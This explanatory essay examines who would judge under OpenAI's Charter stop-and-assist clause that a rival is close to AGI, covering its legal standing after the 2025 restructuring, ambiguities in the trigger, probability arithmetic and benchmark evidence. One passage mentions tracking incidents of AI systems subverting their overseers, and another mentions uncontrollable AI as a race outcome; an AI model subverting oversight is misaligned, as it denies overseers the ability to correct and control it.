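# Who judges that a rival is close to AGI under OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause

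## The clause and its standing today

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of people's work better than they can, benefits everyone. In 2018 it published the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles for pursuing that mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. People who follow the company call this promise the stop-and-assist clause, or sometimes "merge and assist".

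The Charter does not indicate who would decide that the clause applies. That person or body would have to judge how close a rival (here, any other project developing advanced AI) is to AGI, probably without seeing most of the rival's work.

### The text

OpenAI defines AGI near the top of the Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, whether a system is AGI depends on how much paid work it can do better than people without much supervision, and not on whether it is conscious or thinks like a human. OpenAI supplies no list of occupations and no test, so the definition needs a lot of interpretation before anyone could apply it to a particular system.

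In the same paragraph, OpenAI says it will try to build AGI itself, but will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others reach a good outcome. That addition makes the stop-and-assist clause consistent with the mission, because helping a rival build AGI becomes one way to fulfill it.

The clause appears under the heading of long-term safety. OpenAI worries that the late stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves no time for adequate precautions. It therefore commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that gets close to AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of what would trigger this commitment.

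The clause doesn't explain how stopping would end a race, but the reasoning is fairly easy to infer. A developer with a competitor close behind loses a month of its lead for each extra month of safety testing. If the competitor drops out and lends its staff and computers, the leader has time for that testing. A believable promise might help before anyone acts on it, because a leader that expects OpenAI to stand down has less reason to hurry. But this benefit depends on the leader being able to foresee when OpenAI would act, and the clause gives little detail about that.

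A few lines further down, under "Technical leadership," OpenAI says it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. Together, the two principles have OpenAI competing at the cutting edge until the stop-and-assist clause requires it to stop.

The Charter has no named author to ask what "close" was supposed to mean. Its preamble describes a strategy that OpenAI refined over two years with feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation.

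Large AI developers tend to describe their missions in similar terms. *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Maroussia Lévesque's 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, quotes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each professing to work for humanity's benefit. The OpenAI line, about a fiduciary duty to humanity, comes from the Charter, as does the stop-and-assist clause. The clause is more exacting than these mission statements because it describes a situation in which OpenAI would have to give something up, and outsiders could in principle notice if it did not.

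### What OpenAI left unspecified

The only decision-maker in the clause is "we". In 2018 that meant a single nonprofit. OpenAI is now a nonprofit and a company it controls, each with its own board, and the Charter's wording does not distinguish between the two.

OpenAI also did not say what evidence should count. A judge might look at the rival's products, its published research, its spending on computers or the forecasts of outside experts, and the text neither ranks these nor rules any of them out. No one has the task of watching rivals, and no regular review has to consider the question. The two years in the trigger describe how soon the rival might succeed. The Charter sets no limit on how long OpenAI may take to respond once a rival is that close.

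OpenAI describes even the trigger tentatively, calling it "typical" and writing that it "might be" the condition. This leaves OpenAI room to decide that a given case is untypical, or to act on weaker odds. The specifics are to be worked out in "case-by-case agreements", presumably with the rival, who may not want the help or may dislike the terms. The clause does not specify whether OpenAI would still have to stop competing during negotiations or after they had failed, or what assistance would consist of.

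This vagueness has some justification. OpenAI could not know in 2018 who the rival would be or what kind of help it would need, and it acknowledged in the Charter that the timeline to AGI was uncertain. A detailed procedure might well have become outdated. But this defence is strongest if someone fills in the details before they are needed, because a developer that believes a rival is two years from AGI has little time to design a process and a strong commercial interest in its outcome.

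### From the operating agreement to the restructuring agreements

Until October 2025, a contract backed the clause. Under the operating agreement of OpenAI's commercial subsidiary, launched in 2019, the subsidiary's duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics of OpenAI's later restructuring, quoted the agreement in a May 2025 letter to the Attorneys General of California and Delaware. An executive who wanted to ignore the clause because of its cost would have had to contend with the subsidiary's own rules.

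In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors balance a stated public purpose against the interests of shareholders. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity without control of the business. The proposal did not mention the Charter, and according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the stop-and-assist commitment would have lapsed by default. In May 2025, after pressure from both Attorneys General, OpenAI changed course and agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. In a letter to California's Attorney General that month, OpenAI (2025) cited the Charter as the statement of its mission, so it was still relying on the Charter when it needed to show that its purposes had not changed.

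The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI PBC, which runs the business and the research. The Attorneys General of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for commitments, which California recorded in a memorandum and Delaware in a matching statement (together, the restructuring agreements). Both refer to the Charter, but accounts differ on what OpenAI agreed to do with it.

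Paragraph 4 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has the PBC "publish" the Charter, which it describes as the principles the PBC will use to execute the mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), a press release on that state's commitments, puts more weight on use by saying that the PBC is to execute the mission using the Charter's principles. Not For Private Gain, citing California's paragraph 4 and Delaware's paragraph 3, goes further. It holds that the Attorneys General required the PBC to "adopt" the Charter, and that OpenAI has thereby recommitted itself to stopping and assisting.

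The California paragraph does not use the word "adopt", and on a narrow reading OpenAI can satisfy it by keeping a web page online. A broader reading is at least arguable, because OpenAI represented to a state official, in a signed agreement, that these are the principles its company will use, and the Attorney General expressly relied on OpenAI's representations in deciding not to object. If the PBC openly disregarded one of the principles, the representation would begin to look false. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and it is hard to predict how a judge there would treat a promise whose specifics were left for later.

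Delaware's officials do seem to have cared about the point. The coalition quotes an attorney in the Delaware office who told the *Financial Times* that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". The coalition itself is more guarded about the legal effect. To bind the PBC in law, it argues, the commitment would have to appear in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, the founding document that the company files with the state, and it does not appear there. (Lawyers often call such a certificate a "charter" as well, which invites confusion. The OpenAI Charter is a separate document.)

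OpenAI also appears fairly free to revise the text. The California Attorney General's memorandum lists changes that need the nonprofit's prior written approval and others that require 21 days' notice to the state. Neither list includes amendments to the OpenAI Charter, though both include certain amendments to the certificate of incorporation. The memorandum identifies the Charter by its web address and does not reproduce its text. However, AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, holds an unofficial copy, which would make a later edit easy to spot.

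### The April 2026 principles

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a second statement of principles. Its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, lists five of them: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The stop-and-assist promise is absent. The nearest thing to it comes under resilience, where Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" until they have solved serious alignment, safety or societal problems. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend.)

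This is broader than the clause in one respect, since it does not depend on anyone being close to AGI. It is also much weaker, because two developers can work together on a safety problem while still competing, and Altman is describing something he expects without committing OpenAI to do it.

OpenAI's Charter page still carried the clause in August 2026, though some readers took its omission from the April text for a repeal. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, an article for Euronews, Anna Desmarais (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. She compared the 2018 and 2026 texts as two versions of one document, but they are separate documents on separate pages. Altman does not mention the Charter in the April text. He does pledge to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, and a silent repeal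 would be hard to reconcile with that pledge.

So the clause was still a published commitment after April 2026, but it is less clear that it still guides what OpenAI does. In a public policy agenda from June, OpenAI (2026) describes its work as guided by the five new principles, while the Charter page still opens by presenting the Charter as the principles OpenAI uses to execute its mission. In his text, Altman does not explain how the two lists fit together or which should prevail if they conflict.

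The clause could conflict with Altman's first principle, which is to resist the consolidation of power in a few hands. If OpenAI stopped competing and let a rival use its people and computers, the rival would be stronger and have one fewer competitor. *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay of 30 November 2026 by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, describes competition, from a commercial perspective, as driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. The Charter also commits OpenAI to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", but it treats competition late in AGI's development as the greater danger. A person can favour competition in general and still fear it in the last two years before AGI. Still, someone at OpenAI who wanted to argue against invoking the clause could now do so on principle, without mentioning money.

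In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and the company reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, according to material Not For Private Gain (2026) gathered for a September report on the restructuring. When OpenAI made the promise in 2018, it was a nonprofit and had no shareholders who might be disappointed if it stopped competing.

### The request for an explanation

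In November 2025, a few weeks after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain first asked OpenAI to disclose how it would carry out the clause. One of the signatories, Page Hedley, had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, when the Charter appeared.

Ten months later the coalition reviewed the restructuring agreements point by point. It found the Charter still posted with the clause intact and marked OpenAI as compliant with the duty to publish, but noted that OpenAI had given little public indication of how it now regards the obligation. Not For Private Gain therefore raised the question again, as one of eight topics for OpenAI's first annual report on its mission. It wants OpenAI to confirm whether it remains committed to stopping and assisting, and to describe what it has done to prepare. The coalition believes the clause separates OpenAI's mission from that of an ordinary AI company. Elsewhere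 in its own report, it complains that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building AGI, when the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. The difference matters for the clause because a company that exists to build AGI has failed if a rival builds it first.

Paragraph 17 of the California memorandum, one of the restructuring agreements, requires the PBC to issue fully public reports at least once a year that demonstrate progress toward its mission, so the first annual report was due around late October 2026. None had appeared when the coalition wrote in September. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since published one or answered the coalition in some other way. Paragraph 17 does not mention the Charter, and OpenAI could probably comply without mentioning the clause.

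## What the trigger asks a judge to establish

Until OpenAI explains how it would carry out the clause, a judge has to work from the Charter's example trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The judge must decide which systems count as AGI, what "success" means, when the two years start and how likely the rival is to succeed within them. OpenAI's promise also covers only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that comes close to AGI "before we do", and someone has to interpret those words.

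In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a paper on antitrust law, Felstead (2025) asks how OpenAI and the rival would establish that the odds were better than even. Felstead considers it premature to worry about OpenAI shifting the goalposts when "no goalposts exist".

A rival's odds of reaching AGI depend on what the judge means by AGI. Someone who thinks AGI must be able to repair a roof will give much lower odds than someone who counts only desk work, even if they agree on every fact about the rival. It would be better to settle the meaning before seeing the evidence, because a judge who waits can pick whichever meaning gives the convenient answer.

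### Which systems count as AGI

The Charter's bar for AGI is outperforming people at most economically valuable work, but other companies set it elsewhere. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) quotes Google's definition, AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and a Microsoft statement that people often see AGI as the point where AI matches human performance at all tasks. A system that equalled human workers without beating them might be AGI for Google and not for OpenAI. If Google announced that it had built AGI, a judge would still have to check the claim against the Charter's wording. (OpenAI's contract with Microsoft has used a profit-based definition, which is separate from the Charter's.)

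Whether a system outperforms humans at "most" work depends on how work is measured. Suppose a system beats people at every desk job but no manual job. If desk jobs made up 45% of hours worked and 60% of wages (invented figures), the system would outperform humans at most work by wages but not by hours.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, assessed whether independent evaluators could use several definitions of AGI to reach a verdict. The five criteria were whether a definition yields an agreed test, requires breadth, is explicit about autonomy, specifies the human comparison, and keeps a stable meaning over time. The Charter's definition scored "partial" on all five. It compares AGI with human workers in an occupation, but doesn't specify which occupations count, how good the work must be, how much supervision is allowed, or at what cost and speed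 the work must be done. The scores are one author's judgments, and independent scorers have not yet repeated the exercise, but readers can confirm the gaps by reading the definition.

Stability over time could be a serious problem. As AI takes over a kind of work, its price tends to fall and people move into other jobs, so the work people are still paid for is increasingly the work that AI does badly. If the judge measured a system against each new year's jobs, the threshold for AGI might keep moving further away. Some forecasters avoid this by measuring against the economy at a fixed date. Aguilera Briones cites one such threshold, the ability to automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025. A judge could do the same, but OpenAI has not chosen a date.

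Physical work is the first hard case. Nothing in the Charter excludes it, and people pay for nursing, building and cooking. But many researchers leave it out of their definitions of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which proposes measuring AI against the mental abilities of a well-educated adult, deliberately omits motor skills and touch and describes its target as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that definitions based on cognitive tasks seem to exclude physical ones such as locomotion. It also objects to the Charter's definition, on the grounds that a system that is good only at economically valuable work isn't general. That may be a fair criticism of the word "general", but it matters little for the clause, because a judge can apply a usable threshold without a theory of intelligence.

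Under the Charter's wording, then, the judge should count physical work, but this might make the trigger come late. A system that could do all scientific and engineering work at a computer would presumably be dangerous if badly made, and it could help design the robots it needed for physical work. If the judge waited for those robots, much of the race that worried OpenAI in 2018 might already be over.

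The next case is a system that can do most work but that hardly anyone uses yet. The Charter refers to "building" AGI, which suggests that ability is enough. But Aguilera Briones points out that without deploying a system, it is difficult to settle what it could feasibly do. Forecast dates for ability and for use can also be decades apart. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate technical capability from deployment and from wider social change. They cite a survey whose median date for machines that beat people at every task is 69 years earlier than its median for the full automation of labour.

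Another reason to judge a rival by its system's ability is that requiring deployment would delay OpenAI's assistance to more careful projects. A rival that held its system back for safety testing would look further from AGI than one that released everything immediately.

A rival might also have reached AGI already. The sensible reading of OpenAI's promise to act when a rival "comes close" is that it still applies then, though someone could argue that a rival which has finished is no longer close. It would be odd if OpenAI owed help to a rival a year away from AGI but not to one that had built it. In practice, a judge with a vague definition might not recognise that a rival had reached AGI until some time afterwards. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that existing systems were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim could pass under a definition based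 on performance at chosen tasks, but under definitions like the Charter's, the verdict was indeterminate without evidence that AI was replacing labour broadly. Models have improved since the 2024 and 2025 sources Aguilera Briones used, but a better model isn't in itself evidence that AI is replacing labour broadly.

### Success and the two-year window

The plainest reading of "success" is that the rival builds AGI. But elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI describes its own aim as building "safe and beneficial AGI", and someone could argue that success means the same for a rival. On that reading, a rival with a 70% chance of building AGI in two years, and a 60% chance of making it safe if it did, would have a 42% chance of success. OpenAI could then keep competing because the rival's system might be dangerous, although that is when the rival would most need extra time for safety work. OpenAI's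 *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the clause as being about helping others "to advance safety instead of racing with them", which fits the plainer reading better.

The two years presumably run from the day of the judgment. If so, the window moves forward every day, and a judge who finds the chance too low in January has not settled the question for June.

Delays shorten the useful part of the window. If the judge takes three months to decide and the two companies take nine more to agree on terms, OpenAI's help arrives at the start of the second year. The judge's information may also be out of date, and someone who relies on six-month-old facts about a fast-moving rival is assessing how close it was six months ago.

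The rival's chance of success depends partly on OpenAI, whose staff and computers might well help it succeed sooner. The judge therefore has to estimate that chance assuming OpenAI gives no help. Otherwise, the decision to assist could raise the estimate enough to meet the trigger.

### Two readings of "before we do"

"Before we do" might mean that the rival has to be likely to build AGI before OpenAI does, so the judge would have to predict who will probably build it first. It might instead mean only that the rival comes close while OpenAI is still short of AGI. In that case the rival needs a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, even if somebody else is likely to build it a few months earlier.

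Suppose there is a 60% chance that at least one developer builds AGI within two years, and the rival is roughly level with the other leaders. If anyone succeeds in that time, the rival has a 40% chance of being first and a 90% chance of building AGI before the two years end.

| What the rival must be likely to do | Calculation | Chance | Better than even? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build AGI first, within two years | 0.60 × 0.40 | 24% | No |
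| Build AGI within two years, first or not | 0.60 × 0.90 | 54% | Yes |

Nothing about the rival differs between the rows. Two honest judges with identical forecasts could reach opposite verdicts because they parsed three words differently.

If the rival has to be the probable winner, OpenAI would almost never have to stop in a close race. Among four evenly matched developers, each has at most a 25% chance of being first, even if AGI is certain to arrive within the window. If OpenAI has one equal rival, each has at most a 50% chance, which still isn't better than even. Yet OpenAI said it was worried about a close race with no time for precautions. The trigger also mentions only "success", not being first. Both points favour the reading that the rival only has to be close to AGI.

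That reading also has awkward results. OpenAI might have to stop competing while it was the developer most likely to reach AGI first. Two rivals could qualify at the same time, and the Charter has no rule for choosing between them. If other developers made the same promise, several might be obliged to help each other.

A lawyer for OpenAI could also argue from the grammar that the rival must come close to AGI before OpenAI *comes close*. In the example, OpenAI would probably have a chance of about 54% too, so the judge would have to work out which company passed 50% first, and no forecast is precise enough for that.

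### The arithmetic of better than even

If a rival has the same chance *h* of succeeding in each year, provided it has not already succeeded, it fails in both years with probability (1 − *h*)². Its two-year chance of success therefore passes 50% when *h* is above about 29%. If the yearly chance varies, a rival with only a 15% chance in the coming year would still meet the trigger if its chance in the following year were above about 41%, so a judge can't dismiss the trigger by showing that AGI is unlikely this year.

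A judge might start by giving the rival a 25% chance of succeeding within two years. Then a sign of progress appears, such as a model that completes a month-long research project without help. To update the estimate, the judge has to ask how probable that sign would be if the rival were going to succeed in that time, and how probable it would be if not. If the answers are 60% and 30%, the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning that it is twice as probable if the rival will succeed as if it won't.

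The rule for combining the two is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

A 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3. A sign that is twice as likely if the rival will succeed as if it will fail doubles the odds to 2 to 3, or 40%. A second, independent sign with the same ratio raises them to 4 to 3, or 57%, which is past the threshold. A third sign that was half as likely if the rival will succeed as if it will fail would lower the estimate back to 40%.

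The requirement that signs be independent is hard to meet. A single strong internal model might make a rival's chief executive sound confident, lead investors to pay more for the company's shares, and persuade outside forecasters to move their dates earlier. A judge who multiplied the odds once for each sign would count the same model three times. The judge needs to estimate how much each new sign adds after allowing for the earlier ones. If the second sign in the example had a ratio of only 1.2 after the first, the estimate would rise from 40% to 44%, and the trigger would still not be met.

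The starting estimate matters just as much. A judge who began at 10% would need evidence with a combined ratio of more than 9 to pass even odds, while one who began at 25% would need more than 3. The same two independent signs would bring the judge who began at 10% to only 31%. Such disagreements seem common. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

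The judgment still isn't objective, because someone has to supply the ratios. But if judges wrote down their starting estimates and ratios, other people could at least see where they disagreed.

### "Value-aligned, safety-conscious"

Even a rival very close to AGI qualifies for help only if it is "value-aligned," a term the Charter doesn't define. The term probably means that the project shares the Charter's aims, such as spreading the benefits of AGI widely and not using it to concentrate power. It could also mean that the project agrees with OpenAI more generally, which would make it much easier to deny that a rival meets the condition.

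"Safety-conscious" might describe what a rival believes, what it does or how well its precautions work. Beliefs are the easiest of these to claim, and public commitments are not a reliable guide to conduct. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that in 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, and that the company reportedly broke its commitment to give that work 20% of the computing power it had secured. A judge should treat a rival's promises as skeptically as OpenAI's. Better evidence would include whether the rival has delayed a profitable release because of a test result, and who inside the company can order such a delay.

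It is also unclear whether the rival must meet a fixed minimum standard or be at least as careful as OpenAI. Comparing it with OpenAI makes some sense because OpenAI would otherwise keep racing, and a flawed rival might be safer with more time than under pressure. But OpenAI would have to judge its own care as well as a competitor's, and nearly every developer has some incident or missed deadline that a competitor could cite as disqualifying.

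OpenAI applies the better-than-even standard only to the rival's chance of success and does not say how sure the judge must be about the rival's values. A judge who required near-certainty about those values could keep the clause from taking effect in almost any case, however close the rival was to AGI.

The condition has a sound purpose, since OpenAI shouldn't hand its people and computers to a reckless developer. But it excludes the cases that may be the most dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so developers willing to abandon safety may arrive first. If that is right, the leading rival could fail to meet the condition because of the shortcuts that put it in the lead. The clause would then not apply, and OpenAI's only instruction would be to stay at the cutting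 edge.

### The information a judge would need

To estimate a rival's chances and check whether it qualifies, a judge would want to know at least the following.

| Information about the rival | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Its best internal model | This is the rival's true starting point. The released model may be older, or a cheaper version for customers. |
| Its rate of improvement | Two rivals with equally good models are not equally close if one of them improves twice as fast. |
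| Its computing power, including what it has on order | Computing power limits how large a model the rival can train, and how many experiments it can run, before the two years are up. |
| Its unpublished methods | A new technique can make estimates based on spending or past trends far too low. |
| How far AI speeds up its research | Faster research can bring later progress forward into the window. |
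| The obstacles that remain | One unsolved problem, such as reliability on long tasks, can hold back a system that is strong in every other respect. |
| Its plans | The rival may intend to pause, or to spend its computing power on serving customers instead of training. |
| Its safety practice | This decides whether the rival qualifies, and lengthy testing can also delay its success. |

A judge would need some of the same facts about OpenAI, at least if "before we do" requires comparing it with the rival. OpenAI's staff have those facts but lack the rival's, and an outside judge may lack both.

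The effect of AI on research speed matters especially because an error there distorts the rest of the judgment. If a rival has four years of work left at its present pace and AI doubles that pace, it finishes in two years. Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. They suggest that if AI systems substantially automated more than half of AI research, people who expect AGI to be far off would have to revise their assumptions. They also believe that developers are best placed to track this speedup, and that outsiders inferring it from indirect signs would get far less reliable results.

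In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics that include how researchers divide their time, how much of a developer's research spending goes on capital rather than people, and the number of incidents in which AI systems subvert the people overseeing them. They argue that scores on standard tests are a poor substitute because they may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice. A judge could use the figures on time and spending to estimate closeness to AGI, and the incident counts to assess safety practice. But developers would have to collect the data and let a competitor's judge see it.

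### The costs of each mistake

OpenAI can go wrong by yielding to a rival that isn't close, or by failing to yield to one that is.

If OpenAI yields wrongly, it gives up revenue, loses staff and may not be able to rebuild its position. *Against racing to AGI* opposes a race but also presents arguments for one, including that AGI under proper control would bring such large benefits that there is reason to reach it sooner. The public might therefore lose too, since those benefits could come later if OpenAI abandoned good work for no reason.

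Yielding might also fail to slow anyone down. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander guesses that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10%. He argues that staff would probably move to other developers and cloud providers would find other customers, so the leading project might even speed up, while the most safety-conscious company would lose its influence over governments. Alexander is arguing against stopping alone, and he still recommends that companies have merge-and-assist clauses and take them seriously. But his objection partly applies to OpenAI's clause, because assisting a rival deliberately strengthens the leader. That creates more time for safety only if the leader uses the help and its larger lead for that purpose.

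Stopping and assisting could also raise antitrust problems. Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States prohibits certain agreements, and Felstead explains that OpenAI would not be making one if it merely chose on its own to stop competing. But assistance presumably needs the rival's consent, and a court might regard the arrangement as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) finds a similar risk in European Union law, where cooperation is most likely to be unlawful when both companies could have developed the technology alone, when they are "rather near" to launching it, and when no other viable competitor remains. Those conditions could easily be met if a rival were two years from AGI and OpenAI were close behind.

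Failing to yield risks a different kind of harm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race would shorten the time available for alignment work, draw resources away from it and make cooperation harder. At worst, the result is an AI system that nobody can control. A judge who waits can usually look again a few months later, but waiting is the cautious choice only while enough time remains for OpenAI's help to make a difference.

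Whether 50% is the right threshold depends on how these costs compare. Let *B* be the harm that yielding would prevent if the rival really is close, and *C* the harm that yielding would do if it isn't. If *p* is the chance that the rival is close, OpenAI should yield when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or in other words when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The threshold is 50% only if *B* and *C* are equal. *B* includes only the harm that yielding would prevent, so it isn't necessarily far larger than *C*, even when a catastrophe is possible. Suppose a catastrophe counts as 1,000 units of harm and wrongful yielding as 10. If yielding lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, *B* is also 10 and the threshold is 50%. If yielding lowers it by five points, the threshold falls to about 17%. If other developers keep racing and yielding lowers it by only a fifth of a point, the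 threshold rises to about 83%.

These numbers are invented, but they show that the right threshold depends on how many other developers are in the race and on what the rival would do with extra time. OpenAI could not have known either in 2018, though the clause's tentative wording allows a different threshold.

A single threshold may be the wrong design. Aguilera Briones distinguishes definitions that trigger protective action early, which can tolerate false alarms, from definitions that settle whether AGI has arrived, which can't. Stopping and assisting resembles both, because OpenAI would do it as a precaution but couldn't easily undo it. OpenAI could act in stages, for example by drafting terms and moving some of its own researchers to safety work at a 20% chance, and making the full handover only when the chance is above 50%. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* also recommends that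 cooperation begin as early as possible. It notes that the European ban on anticompetitive agreements doesn't cover a company that shifts its own research towards safety without any understanding with the leader.

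## What released models and benchmark scores show

Much of what a judge would want to know about a rival is secret, but outsiders can test its released models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and compare the scores with those of other models or of people. A judge would probably start with these scores because they are recent, cheap to obtain and available without the rival's consent.

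### Tests that models have outgrown

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems. When Epoch launched the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes Tier 4 as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish a good model from a better one.

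Models went from solving almost none of Tier 4 to solving almost all of it in fourteen months, well within the clause's two-year window. A rival's failure on a test today is therefore weak evidence that its models will still fail when the window ends. Passing doesn't show that AGI has arrived either, because very few jobs consist of solving hard problems with known answers.

Models have saturated other tests too. In September Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, dropped a well-known set of graduate-level science questions for this reason. Its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists fourteen retired tests, some of them replaced by harder versions. The company also removed 30 of the 70 problems in a physics benchmark because seven leading models had solved them on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40. If it can also solve the 30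 easier ones, it would have scored 84% on the full set. Because testers keep choosing problems that current models fail, a middling score may only reflect how the problems were selected.

A test that every model fails gives a rough upper bound on what models can do, but such tests are getting expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

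### Indexes and rankings

Any single test is narrow, so several organisations combine tests into one score. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. The index averages nine tests, with knowledge work, coding, science and a general category each carrying a quarter of the weight. The company keeps the questions or answers private for 60% of the index, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the tests. The top of the ranking changed quickly after the launch.

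| Date in 2026 | Leading models |
|---|---|
| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) 58, GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) 57, GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) 55. Google's best, Gemini 4 Argon, has 50. |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) takes first place with 59. |
| 18 November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) and Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) are both ahead of Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, on 61. |

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) notes that only selected users could try Carbon when it took the lead. Three weeks later, when *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) came out, Google was third, even though it had released a better model in the meantime. If OpenAI's duty to stop competing depended on which company ranked first, that duty could have begun and ended within a month.

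The ranking also depends on how the company combines the tests. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a tie between Argon and GPT-6 Astra at 53 on 30 September, under an earlier version of the index. Four weeks later, under version 5, Astra led by seven points. Spending affects scores even more, with Opus 5.5 scoring 35 when set to think briefly and 58 at its maximum setting, which costs about ten times as much per task.

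The Epoch Capabilities Index statistically places models on one scale even if they took different tests. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra leads the index with 166, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 has 164. In software engineering, though, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A judge who cares most about AI speeding up AI research might give more weight to the software score and therefore consider Fable 5.1 the leader.

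None of these scales has a point marked AGI. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI scores, unlike temperature scales, don't have equal steps, so a five-point gain may reflect a small improvement or an enormous one. In his view, benchmark scores can usually rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another. If he is right, a judge can use an index to see roughly who is ahead, but not how far anyone is from AGI.

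The Charter compares AI with people at work, and some tests now do too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is one small research organisation, so its tasks represent little of the economy, but the results are closer to the Charter's question than a mathematics score. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested a wider range of work, with 206 tasks in areas such as law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite doing badly at software engineering. They deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate to focus on work where the best models are worth paying for, so a model could master all 206 tasks and still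 fall well short of "most economically valuable work".

A different kind of ranking relies on people's preferences. On the website Arena, a visitor puts a question to two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by *d* points should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of their contests, so a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the time. A model can be clearly first on such a ranking and still lose almost half its comparisons with the runner-up.

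Voters may also reward style. Artificial Analysis tests models on long office projects, using paired comparisons along with marking schemes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 led that test in late October. Carbon beat Argon on it by 126 points overall, but by 293 points on presentation and only 120 on the quality of its analysis. Preference ratings capture something customers care about, but they are weak evidence of whether a model could do a job without supervision.

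### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, expresses ability in units of human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the paper that introduced the method, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. They then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t* is

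1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *h* is the horizon and *b* describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If *b* were 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon would reach 80% success only on tasks of two hours or less. Most employers would want better than 80%.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months. At that rate, it would double six times in two years, growing by a factor of 64. A horizon of two working days of programming would become about half a working year.

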